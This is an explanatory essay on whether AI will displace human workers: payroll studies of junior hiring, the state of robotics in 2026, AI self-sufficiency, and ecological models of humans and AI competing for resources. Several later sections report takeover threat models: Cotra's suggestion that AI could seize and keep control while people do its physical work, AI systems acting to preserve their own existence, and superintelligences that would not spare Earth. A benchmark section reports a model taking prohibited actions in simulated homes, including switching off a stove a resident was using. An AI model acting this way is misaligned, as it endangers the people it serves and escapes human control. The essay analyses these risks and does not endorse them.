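People use AI much more in office jobs than in manual ones. Kording and Marinescu cite records from Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, which show less use in transport, food preparation and healthcare support. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares models that predict which jobs AI will affect, and those published since 2021 consistently rate physical occupations as less exposed. High exposure doesn't necessarily mean less demand for workers, since AI may help them rather than replace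 them. Economists have to look at employment to find out which is happening.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which provides payroll services to American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

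Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace. This gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young workers, and the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no sign of widespread job losses.

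Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group, but not in occupations where people most often worked with Claude. We would expect this if AI were a substitute for workers in some jobs and a complement in others. One possible reason the young suffer more is that they rely on knowledge from textbooks, which AI also has, while older workers know things nobody has written down.

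Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge reasons for caution. When they adjust for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. The drop is hard to interpret, since AI may be affecting graduates' jobs precisely because those jobs depend on formal knowledge. A national survey also shows a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, which could be chance, compared with about 13 in the payroll data.

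Some economists think remote work, rather than AI, is the real cause of the fall in junior hiring. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. Each factor alone predicted a similar fall in the share of new hires who were junior. When Lambert and Schindler included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI became much smaller and often indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that junior staff are harder to supervise and learn more slowly at a distance, which makes them less attractive to hire.

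The timing partly supports this explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were roughly back to their earlier position by November 2022, but then kept declining for more than three years. When they used Lambert and Schindler's method on their own data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work can't fully explain the slower growth in those jobs, but the payroll data don't show how much of the decline AI caused.

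Even if remote work caused most of the decline, that would do little to support the argument from embodiment. An employer who lets someone work from home has found that the job doesn't require a body in the office. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* makes a similar point in its title. A manager who already emails tasks to a junior analyst and gets spreadsheets back can send the same tasks to a program.

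*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the monthly survey behind official American figures to look for an effect of AI on unemployment in the summer of 2026. It found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to graduate unemployment, though this wider measure didn't rise significantly either. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site, gives the summer rate as 7.3%. Summer averages since 2022 had ranged from 6.3% to 7.8%, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*.

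This finding is compatible with the 19% gap. A graduate who can't get a programming job may take one in a shop, which leaves programming with one fewer young worker but doesn't raise unemployment. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in exposed ones, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. Surveys of this kind also include few young people in any one occupation, so a moderate effect is hard to detect.

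It is too early to say that workers in general are crowding into physical jobs. Kording and Marinescu cite estimates that AI has reduced the share of workers in jobs such as food preparation, because firms that don't use AI have grown more slowly. In their model, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in physical jobs rises, so they would expect AI to be raising average wages for now.

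### Work that customers want from a person

Robots could end the scarcity of physical labour, but they couldn't supply work that customers want precisely because a human does it. A machine that ran 100 metres in five seconds would not win an Olympic medal, and chess programs have not replaced grandmasters in human tournaments. Better engineering could not change this. Sprinters are protected because they are human, not because they have bodies, since a robot sprinter also has a body and still can't enter.

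Live performance is a little less secure. Some people go to a concert to watch a particular violinist take risks in front of them, and they wouldn't accept a recording or a robot instead. Others mainly want to hear the music, and a hotel manager who wants pleasant music in the lobby may not care who or what plays it. Even a violinist with a devoted audience competes with AI for their time if they could stay at home with entertainment that AI has made for them.

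Care can involve both physical help and company. A patient who can't get out of bed needs to be lifted, and might prefer a robot to do it for the sake of privacy. They may also want company from someone who understands illness from experience. If robots did the lifting, a hospital could give its carers more time to talk to patients, or it could employ fewer carers.

People may also accept a machine more readily than expected. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports that Anthropic's usage data show high exposure to AI in social jobs such as teaching, coaching and advising. But many of the users may be teachers preparing lessons, so the data don't show that people have given up their human teachers. Kording and Marinescu cite evidence that American school districts with virtual lessons during the pandemic did significantly worse. Many pupils evidently need an adult in the room,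 though perhaps as much for supervision as for human contact.

Customer demand for human workers is hard to measure. Kording and Marinescu report that about 30% of American workers need to use their feet or legs in their jobs. But that figure includes warehouse workers, whom most customers never meet, and leaves out therapists who work sitting down. There are probably many fewer workers whose customers specifically want a human than workers who do physical work.

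Workers' total pay would depend on how much people spend on human work and how much the economy grows. Suppose workers now receive $60 of every $100 of income, and machines eventually do everything except the work that customers insist on getting from people. If people spend 10% of their income on such work, and all of it goes to the workers, the economy would have to grow sixfold for workers' total pay to match what it is now. If people spend 30%, the economy would have to double. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls to zero. Here it would stay above zero as long as the percentage held steady, because machines could not do all the valuable work.

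The percentage might even rise. As manufactured goods and software get cheaper, people have more money left for piano lessons and restaurants with human waiters. People only have time for so many concerts, but a single elderly person could keep several carers busy.

Whether ordinary workers would benefit depends on the kind of service. A few athletes can entertain a billion television viewers, so if people spent twice as much on sport, much of the money might go to those who are already rich. A carer can look after only a few people at a time, so care could employ millions. Higher pay for carers would raise wages elsewhere, because a café would have to pay more to keep a waiter who could become a carer. But if displaced office workers can learn care work quickly, their numbers will hold down carers' pay.

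Workers can lose income even when no machine replaces them, because their customers also need money. A translator who has lost her clients to AI may cancel her piano lessons, and then her piano teacher earns less. If most income went to the owners of computers and robots, demand for human services would depend on how much those owners chose to buy, or on how much governments taxed them to pay for teachers and carers.

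## Can AI act in the physical world without human hands?

In the simple economy described earlier, scarce physical work kept wages up only until robots arrived. That point comes when machines can do ordinary jobs such as carrying a sofa up a flight of stairs. Even without a robot, though, an AI system can affect the physical world by sending instructions to people.

### Easy for toddlers, hard for machines

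In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, recalls that programs for pure reasoning were by then about as good as first-year university students at tasks such as calculus. The best robot programs performed much worse than a six-month-old child, taking hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failing completely. Twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon University had built two computers that played chess as well as the world's top 100 players, but a robot that could move the pieces was still complicated and unreliable. People now call this pattern Moravec's paradox.

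Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very good at both. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and in absolute terms we do it badly. We consider chess hard and picking up a cup easy because we judge them by how much effort they take us, which is a poor guide to how much computation they require.

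This is plausible, but a skill's age doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to automate. Animals have long recognised things by sight, yet computers learned to label photographs well before any robot could tidy a bedroom. One difference is that the internet contains billions of photographs but hardly any record of what hands feel and do.

Moravec expected faster computers to close the gap. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he estimated that matching a human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. He predicted that by 2010 robots as big as people would dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish, and that by 2040 robots would have human intelligence. The AI chip compared with the brain earlier performs about ten times as many operations a second as he thought necessary. Instructions and arithmetical operations aren't quite the same, but a shortage of computing power no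 longer looks like the main reason robots are clumsy. Moravec allowed for this, writing that if robots still couldn't master some skill once they had enough computing power, scientists would have to find out what brains have that computers lack.

### From camera images to movements

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn pictures and an instruction into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of how engineers design, train and deploy them, cites Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a model for general-purpose robotics from November 2026.

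Suppose the owner of the furniture shop tells a robot arm to put a cushion on a sofa. Designs differ, but the process is roughly this:

1. Cameras photograph the scene, often with one of them on the robot's wrist. The model divides each picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
2. The model also turns the words of the instruction into lists of numbers, and usually adds the current angles of the robot's joints.
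3. A large neural network combines all these numbers. The network usually began as a model trained on pictures and text from the internet, so it can tell a cushion from a cat before it has ever controlled a robot.
4. The last part of the model produces movements instead of words. It gives numbers for how far to move the arm, how to turn the wrist and whether to close the gripper, often for the next second or so.
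5. Ordinary control software drives the motors to those positions. The cameras take new pictures, and the process starts again.

If the cushion slips, the next pictures will show it and the model can correct the movement. But if the gripper hides the cushion from the cameras, the model may not detect the slip unless the robot has some sense of touch.

The model learns to produce movements mostly from human demonstrations. Roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), describes the usual method. An operator moves one robot by hand while an identical robot copies it, or controls a robot with a headset and handheld controllers. The operator repeats a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. During training, the model predicts the operator's movements from camera images, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to bring the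 predictions closer to the actual movements.

Remote operation is a sensible way to collect data, but it makes videos of robots hard to interpret. A humanoid that folds a shirt on film may be running a trained model, or a person with a headset may be controlling it from the next room. Either way, the video shows that the robot's arms and hands are good enough to fold a shirt. It shows that a program can control them only if the robot is autonomous, and even then a single video doesn't show how many attempts failed.

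Remote operation is also much older than recent AI. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) notes that people began handling radioactive material with remote manipulators in the late 1940s and have since used such machines for surgery and underwater construction.

### How well robots work in 2026

Published success rates mean little without the number of trials and the conditions. *LM-X* (2026) compared three models on seven tasks using real robots, with 20 trials of each task. The paper's own model succeeded in 73.5% of trials, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 in 50.7%, and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, in 36.4%. Results varied widely between tasks. GR00T did better than the paper's own model on one task, and π0.5 failed all 20 trials of another. All three models had extra training on demonstrations of the same tasks, so the results don't show how a robot would perform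 on a task it had never practised.

Twenty trials also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A robot that succeeds in 16 of 20 trials could have a true success rate between about 56% and 94%.

*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports a higher figure, an average of 92.5% on short, familiar tasks for one arm, with ten runs per task. For longer tasks, the paper gives credit for each completed step. Its model scored 86.6% on cleaning a table, a three-step task, which corresponds to 26 of the 30 steps in ten runs. A customer would care more about how often the robot finished the whole job, which was between six and eight of the ten runs, depending on how the four failed steps were distributed.

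Outside tests can produce much lower scores. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a benchmark designed for other laboratories to repeat cheaply, tested seven models in more than 800 runs. One model, ACT, succeeded in 18% of runs under familiar conditions and 8% when the conditions changed. ACT is older and much smaller than the leading models, so its scores are a poor guide to the best robots of 2026. But the drop is typical of robots, which often learn a task in one setting and fail at it in another.

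*HomeLoop* (2026) tested how well a model could control a robot and household devices in simulated homes. Google's Gemma model passed 42.0% of 174 task-home combinations across ten unfamiliar homes, compared with 60.3% on the same tasks in the main test house. It also took prohibited actions in 15 of the runs in the unfamiliar homes, but in none in the main house. In seven of the eight homes where researchers tested one cooking task, it switched off the stove while a resident was using it. A physical robot might well do worse, because real homes are messier than simulated ones.

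Robots already in commercial use tend to do one kind of job. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) describes the package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded. They run autonomously but drop a package a few times an hour, and human operators then help. Waymo's robot taxis likewise rely on people who log in remotely when a car meets an unfamiliar situation. This much help can be acceptable if one person looks after many machines. According to Moravec, however, industrial customers in the 1990s wanted mobile robots to work for six months without trouble, and rejected some that got stuck in corners or fell down stairs after a flawless month.

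Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how many robots of each kind manufacturers made in 2025:

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

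Humanoid production is growing fastest, but from a very low base. Denain and Rivière report that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Humanoids therefore probably replace fewer workers today than other robots do, even though they look the most like a replacement for a human worker.

### Brooks on touch

Whether that changes soon depends partly on whether robots' main weakness is their bodies or the programs that control them. Brooks thinks the companies building humanoids have neglected touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Muscles and tendons also sense force. Tesla and the robotics company Figure still plan to train humanoids largely on videos of people using their hands, which don't record touch or force.

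A demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden suggests that a robot without a sense of touch would struggle to handle small objects. A woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

Brooks also argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded because they learned from huge amounts of data that engineers had first put into a suitable form. The engineers could do this because people already had good ways to record and transmit sounds, pictures and words, such as the telephone, the camera and writing. Nobody has a comparable technology for storing a touch and playing it back. Brooks therefore expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away, and he calls the idea that they will replace human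 manual workers within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

Brooks sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he bothers if humanoids will soon take over. His business gives him a reason to be sceptical of humanoids, but he also has decades of experience with robots that customers buy.

Binder replies that people farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers on a cable and no sense of touch. He concludes that simple hands are enough under intelligent control. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because the wearer can feel some of the cable's tension and has a lifetime's experience of handling things.

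The match demonstration also supports Binder to some extent, since the woman does eventually light the match. A robot that took 28 seconds per match but worked 24 hours a day could light three-quarters as many matches as a person who took seven seconds and worked eight hours. However, the woman could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, which many robots can't measure well.

Engineers may also be able to avoid the problem. A robot could combine a crude pressure sensor with other sensors, much as some self-driving cars use laser range-finders to supplement cameras that are worse than human eyes. Factories could fit their machines with bigger knobs. Bigger knobs would help a company that builds a new factory for robots, but not a homeowner who wants a robot to hang up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, one of the challenges Holson has set for humanoids.

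Remote operation is one way to test who is right. If a skilled operator can make a robot hang up the shirt, the robot's hands are good enough, and the control program is the problem when the robot fails on its own. If no operator can do it, the problem may be the robot's body, or the operator may not be getting enough information from the robot's hands.

### Goldberg on data

Goldberg is more concerned about the shortage of training data. A person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train a large model. Robots need recordings that combine video with the commands sent to the motors, and the largest such collection made by operating robots remotely contained about one year of data. He calculates that at that rate, a robot model with as much data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

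Goldberg doesn't expect collecting the data to take 100,000 years, and the figure is best taken as a measure of the data gap. If the amount collected each year doubled annually, the total would pass 100,000 years' worth in 17 years. Ten thousand robots recording around the clock would collect that much in ten years. Robots may also need less data than language models did, since they can start from a model that already recognises objects such as cushions. But 10,000 robots welding the same type of car door would produce a lot of data with very little variety.

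Other sources of training data have drawbacks. Simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but badly for handling objects, where friction and tiny changes in shape matter. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from flat pictures.

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are fully general. Engineers can combine learned models with older methods based on geometry and physics to make a robot reliable at a narrow job, then use the data from that job to teach it related ones. Ambi's machines collected 22 years' worth of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages.

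People who expect larger models and more data to be enough could accept most of this. Goldberg believes that general learning methods will eventually surpass traditional engineering and that general-purpose robots will become common. He disagrees with the optimists mainly about timing. Binder expects general progress in AI to speed up robotics, because a system that could do every remote job would have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, and so could operate a robot. This is probably right if "every remote job" includes operating robots remotely, but then the argument assumes much of what it is supposed to show. A system could be excellent at law, accounting and programming and still be unable to grip a wet glass with the right force.

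### Acting through people and equipment

An AI system without a body can act in the physical world through people, without waiting for better robots. If a shop owner gives an AI agent access to the shop's email and a payment card, and asks it to have a sofa delivered to a third-floor flat, the agent can book a van, warn the driver about the narrow stairs and pay the invoice. Two people then carry the sofa up. Delivery drivers already follow routes chosen by software, and some warehouse workers take instructions from a computerised voice in a headset, so taking instructions from an agent would not be a great change for them.

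In this example, the agent competes with the clerk who used to arrange deliveries and creates work for the people who make them. Physical jobs usually include some planning, which a bodiless system can take over. It still depends on people for information, such as a photograph showing that the sofa got scratched on the way up.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, imagine people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI system tells them exactly what to do. A worker with no training could then repair a specialised machine, because the system would supply the expertise. Lee thinks an AI model could in theory run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

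If AI could successfully guide workers through an earpiece, it would also change which human skills are scarce. Employers now pay a technician for both her manual work and her knowledge. With AI supplying the knowledge, they could hire anyone with steady hands, so the technician would compete with an untrained person working with a bodiless system.

Equipment is often easier for an AI to direct than people are. A pipetting robot in a laboratory follows a program that specifies how much liquid to move between which containers. A language model can write the program, read the measurements and choose the next experiment. Binder notes that language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. In a factory, a machine tool can cut a part from a digital design without a person guiding the blade. The more automated a workplace already is, the more an AI without a body can do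 there. But somebody usually still has to refill containers, replace worn blades and clear jams.

### What keeps AI running

AI systems also depend on people for their existence. Miners dig up the raw materials, technicians run the chip factories, and engineers repair power lines and cooling pumps. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. Nobody has counted them, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and find out which steps still need people.

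In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone for when this dependence would end. AI would be self-sufficient once AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Reaching this milestone depends on what people have built as well as on how capable AI is, because even a brilliant system would stop when the power failed if it controlled no robots.

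To keep running, a self-sufficient AI system would have to repair power stations, replace failed chips and maintain its data centres. It would need robots for these jobs, and other robots to repair those. To grow, it would have to mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new data centres. Over longer periods, it would have to replace exhausted materials, cope with pollution from its own industry and prepare for rare disasters such as solar storms. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that such a system would need, from self-repair to energy supply, and suggests that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century. This estimate is weak evidence because it comes from asking language models to rate how difficult each technology would be.

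Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years of her proposal and more likely than not will do so within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

Lee and Cotra disagree partly about bodies and partly about knowledge. Lee points out that a human body can work for decades and that a cut finger heals, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is useless to a business. Cotra thinks poor control is a bigger obstacle than poor hardware. Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of people who look after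 particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will have good reason to train AI systems on this kind of work, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

Lee's doubts about speed come from watching other robots. Six years before the debate, he wrote that small delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, seemed about to spread everywhere. They worked well, but they still haven't done so.

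Manufacturing also sets a limit. Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027. Factories take time to build, and current production of the precise gears used in humanoid joints would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. If AI then needed 30 million workers and each robot replaced one person, making enough robots at 10 million a year would take three years, provided few broke down.

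Growth could speed up later if robots built more robots. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide this process, which researchers at the organisation Forethought call an industrial explosion, into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines reproduce themselves, and finally manufacturing becomes precise to the level of atoms. They also discuss a case for an economy that doubles every week. Binder estimates slower growth from official American data on what 402 industries buy from each other. By his estimate, if machines could do all the work with existing production methods, physical output could double about once a year, because the economy could put most of its output into building more machines and wouldn't run out of workers to operate them.

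Binder doesn't think that a few tasks only people can do would prevent this. If people were still necessary for one task in 20, everyone who used to do the other 19 could switch to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. The arithmetic is right, but the argument depends on people being able to move to wherever the remaining work is and learn to do it. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its work. That person has to be at the mine when something goes wrong, so a displaced translator in Leeds couldn't easily fill the job.

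### Partner or rival?

AI depends on particular people, and they are mostly not the ones it competes with, so its dependence doesn't make it a partner to humanity as a whole. A company that builds data centres may pay electricians more than they have ever earned, and the model running in those data centres may take a translator's clients in the same week.

The words "partner" and "rival" may also suggest too much. A forklift depends on mechanics without being anyone's partner, and companies, not the systems themselves, hire the people who maintain present AI systems. But a system can compete with the translator without having any view about her.

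The dependence might matter more for control. Yamakawa suggests that people could use their physical abilities to bargain with AI systems, and might deliberately delay the systems' self-sufficiency to keep this advantage. He also warns that if AI systems were meant to maintain their own existence, the delay could entrench conflict between them and people. People would first have to bargain with the companies that own the systems, and they would need to act together. A company can replace one electrician who refuses to repair a data centre, but a strike by all the workers on a power grid would shut down everything that runs on it.

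Rulers can also depend on the people they rule, as kings depended on peasants for food. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical tasks. If a system did seek to keep itself running, its dependence would give it a reason to keep those people alive and working, but not to let them decide anything.

How many people AI needs matters as much as whether it needs any. If it needs tens of millions, they will live in many countries under many governments, and it would be hard to keep them all working against their will. If it needs only a thousand, whoever controls the system might only have to find that many people who could be paid or forced to keep working.

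## Do humans and AI need the same resources?

Even if AI systems take over much of people's work, they might not compete with people for resources, because people need food, drinking water and air, while computers need electricity and chips. Buying another processor does not directly reduce anyone's food supply.

### Different needs in a large universe

This claim is most convincing for a distant future in which AI systems could leave Earth. Humans can't live anywhere else without taking air, water and warmth with them. Machines don't breathe, and oxygen and moisture corrode them. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) predicted that as machines became smarter, "space will be theirs".

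Space also has far more energy and matter than Earth. *The Limits to AIs*, an essay Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude, notes that a solar panel in space at our distance from the Sun receives 1,360 watts per square metre without interruption, while the best sites on Earth average about 200. The Moon's soil contains silicon and aluminium, the main materials for solar panels, and asteroids may be a good source of iron and nickel. Less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light reaches Earth. An AI system that could use the rest would seem to have little reason to take farmland from humans.

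The usual reply is that the nearest resources are the cheapest to obtain. The oceans hold almost unlimited water, but towns and farmers still argue over rivers because river water costs less than desalinated seawater. Similarly, a company that needs power for a data centre next year will buy it from the local grid. Anyone building solar panels in space would first need mines, factories and rockets on Earth.

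Moving into space might not end the overlap either. The essay *on eating the sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, so the largest nearby store of energy and matter is one that people already depend on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, argues that the size of the solar system would not protect us. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, imagines AI systems that surround the Sun with a shell of solar collectors. To keep Earth alive, they would have to leave a gap in the shell. We can calculate how much sunlight this would cost them from Earth's radius and its distance from the Sun:

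Earth's share = (radius ÷ (2 × distance))² = (6.4 million m ÷ 300 billion m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault could easily give $77 to any particular stranger, but being able to afford it isn't enough to make him do so. Yudkowsky concludes that AI systems with no interest in people would not give up even that share of sunlight for them.

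This is a good answer to anyone who relies only on the size of the solar system. But it assumes that the systems would want as much energy as they could get and would not care about us, and that assumption needs a separate argument. The calculation also shows how little energy the systems would lose by sparing Earth. If they cared about people even slightly, or if someone could make them obey a law, the loss would hardly matter. Yudkowsky makes a similar point himself. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need only about 800 gigawatts, not counting farming. Farming needs much more energy because crops turn very little of the sunlight they receive into food, but the total would still be tiny compared with the Sun's output.

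Trading with the machines might not earn people enough to pay for their sunlight. In the earlier example of comparative advantage, a translator and a much faster computer can both gain from trade, but she might still not earn enough to live on. Yudkowsky compares such people to horses after the arrival of cars. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work was not always worth the hay it ate. Likewise, the machines might get more out of Earth's sunlight by using it themselves than by leaving it to people and buying what people produce.

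### Complete competitors

Ecologists have a principle that when two species need the same things, one tends to displace the other. In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause published experiments in which he kept two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, on the same food. *The Ecological Niche* (Justus, 2021) explains that when conditions stayed constant and there was nowhere to hide, one species always drove the other to extinction.

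Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarized the principle as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations that don't interbreed live in the same place and fill exactly the same ecological niche, the one that multiplies even slightly faster will eventually replace the other completely.

Hardin illustrates this with a bank that has only two depositors. It pays one of them 2% interest a year and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach $2 million, the bank takes $1 million, in proportion to what each of them has. The second depositor eventually ends up with practically everything, but if they start with equal savings, it takes about 47,000 years for the second depositor to get 99% of the money.

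Researchers disagree about whether we can learn anything about nature from the principle. If two similar species continue to live together, a believer can always say that they must differ in some way nobody has noticed. Hardin admits this and says facts alone can't prove or disprove the principle. He compares it to Newton's law that a body keeps moving in a straight line unless a force acts on it, which also can't be tested on its own because gravity acts on everything. He thinks scientists have to test the whole theory that such a law belongs to. But Justus reports that one ecologist called the principle a tautology and another called it "untestable" and "of little scientific utility". A reply to Hardin in *Science*, *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), warned that such a "trite maxim" could lead people to neglect important evidence.

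The laboratory evidence for competitive exclusion is fairly good. Hardin describes more than a decade of experiments by Thomas Park, who put two species of flour beetle in closed containers. One species always died out, though not always the same one, even when Park kept the conditions as constant as he could. Evidence from the wild is weaker. The review *Competitive exclusion, coexistence and community structure* re-examined three well-known cases, including red and grey squirrels, and found it unlikely that competition explained them. Many species of plankton also live together in the same water on the same few nutrients, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the principle.

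Even if the principle is true, it doesn't apply directly to humans and AI, because they are not complete competitors. Data centres don't need food, for example. But one population can sometimes drive out another even when their needs only partly overlap, so this difference doesn't guarantee that humans and AI can coexist.

### When a partial overlap is enough

The standard model of competition between two populations is the Lotka–Volterra model, which Gause used to explain his experiments. Its equation for population 1 is

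dN₁/dt = r₁ × N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + a₁₂ × N₂) / K₁)

where:

- N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations.
- dN₁/dt is how fast population 1 is growing, or shrinking if the number is negative.
- r₁ is how fast population 1 grows, in proportion to its size, when there is no crowding.
- K₁ is the carrying capacity, the largest population 1 that the environment can support if population 2 is absent.
- a₁₂ is how much one member of population 2 holds back population 1, compared with one extra member of population 1.

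The part in the outer brackets is the fraction of places still free for population 1. If a₁₂ is 0, population 2 takes none of population 1's places, and if it is 1, each member of population 2 takes as much as a member of population 1. The equation for population 2 is the same, with 1 and 2 swapped.

Suppose the overlap is modest, with a₁₂ and a₂₁ both equal to 0.3, so that ten members of either population limit the other's growth as much as three of its own members would. If both carrying capacities are 100, growth stops when N₁ + 0.3 × N₂ = 100 and N₂ + 0.3 × N₁ = 100. Both populations survive and settle at 100 ÷ 1.3, or about 77, instead of the 100 each would reach alone.

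Now suppose population 2 finds an extra source of food that population 1 can't use, which raises K₂ to 1,000. As population 2 approaches 1,000, it takes up 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 places, but the environment has only 100 places for population 1. Population 1 shrinks until it disappears, even though the overlap is no greater than before.

| Carrying capacity of population 2 | Final size of population 1 | Final size of population 2 |
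|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77 | 77 |
| 200 | 44 | 187 |
| 300 | 11 | 297 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Population 1 dies out once K₂ reaches about 333, but it has lost most of its members well before then. Something similar could happen to weasels near a village full of cats. The cats get most of their food from their owners, so there can be many more cats than the local mice would support. If each cat also catches a few mice, the weasels may go hungry.

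This makes the abundance of space less reassuring. Energy from space would allow more AI systems to exist, and if each one still used a little of what people need, people could end up worse off. But if the systems moved away from Earth, each one would probably take much less from people. In the model, the effect on people depends on a₁₂ multiplied by N₂. Suppose space raises K₂ to 10,000 and lowers a₁₂ to 0.005. Population 1 would then settle at about 50, which is worse than when both carrying capacities were 100 but much better than extinction.

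However, the model fits AI poorly. It describes populations that grow by themselves until they run out of room, and AI systems don't reproduce as organisms do. A company can start ten thousand copies of an AI system and shut them down the same day, and how many it runs depends on its customers, budget and supply of chips. K₂ would therefore depend largely on what people decide. K₁ isn't fixed either, since people can grow more food on the same land, and AI might help them do so. Nobody has measured a₁₂ for humans and AI, and it isn't clear how anyone would. Justus notes that Gause never explained how to calculate these numbers from what organisms eat and how they live, even for microbes.

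Bardi thinks the ecological reasoning still applies. Companies copy and modify the models that work well and discard the rest, so AI systems evolve, although people do the selecting. He adds that bacteria compete without wanting anything. This seems right but incomplete, because people's role in the selection makes a difference. Wheat has replaced forests and wild grasses over huge areas because farmers planted it there. The wild plants did lose land to wheat, but farmers decided how much.

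### Pricing people out

Moravec described how people could lose their resources in a market economy. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was alarmed by this argument. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought it to a wide audience by quoting it at length from Moravec's book *Robot*.

Moravec compares competition from robots to what happened when a land bridge joined North and South America. Northern mammals with slightly more effective bodies and brains displaced nearly all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, he argues, superior robots would displace humans in the same way. Robotic industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach". People who couldn't afford the necessities of life would die out.

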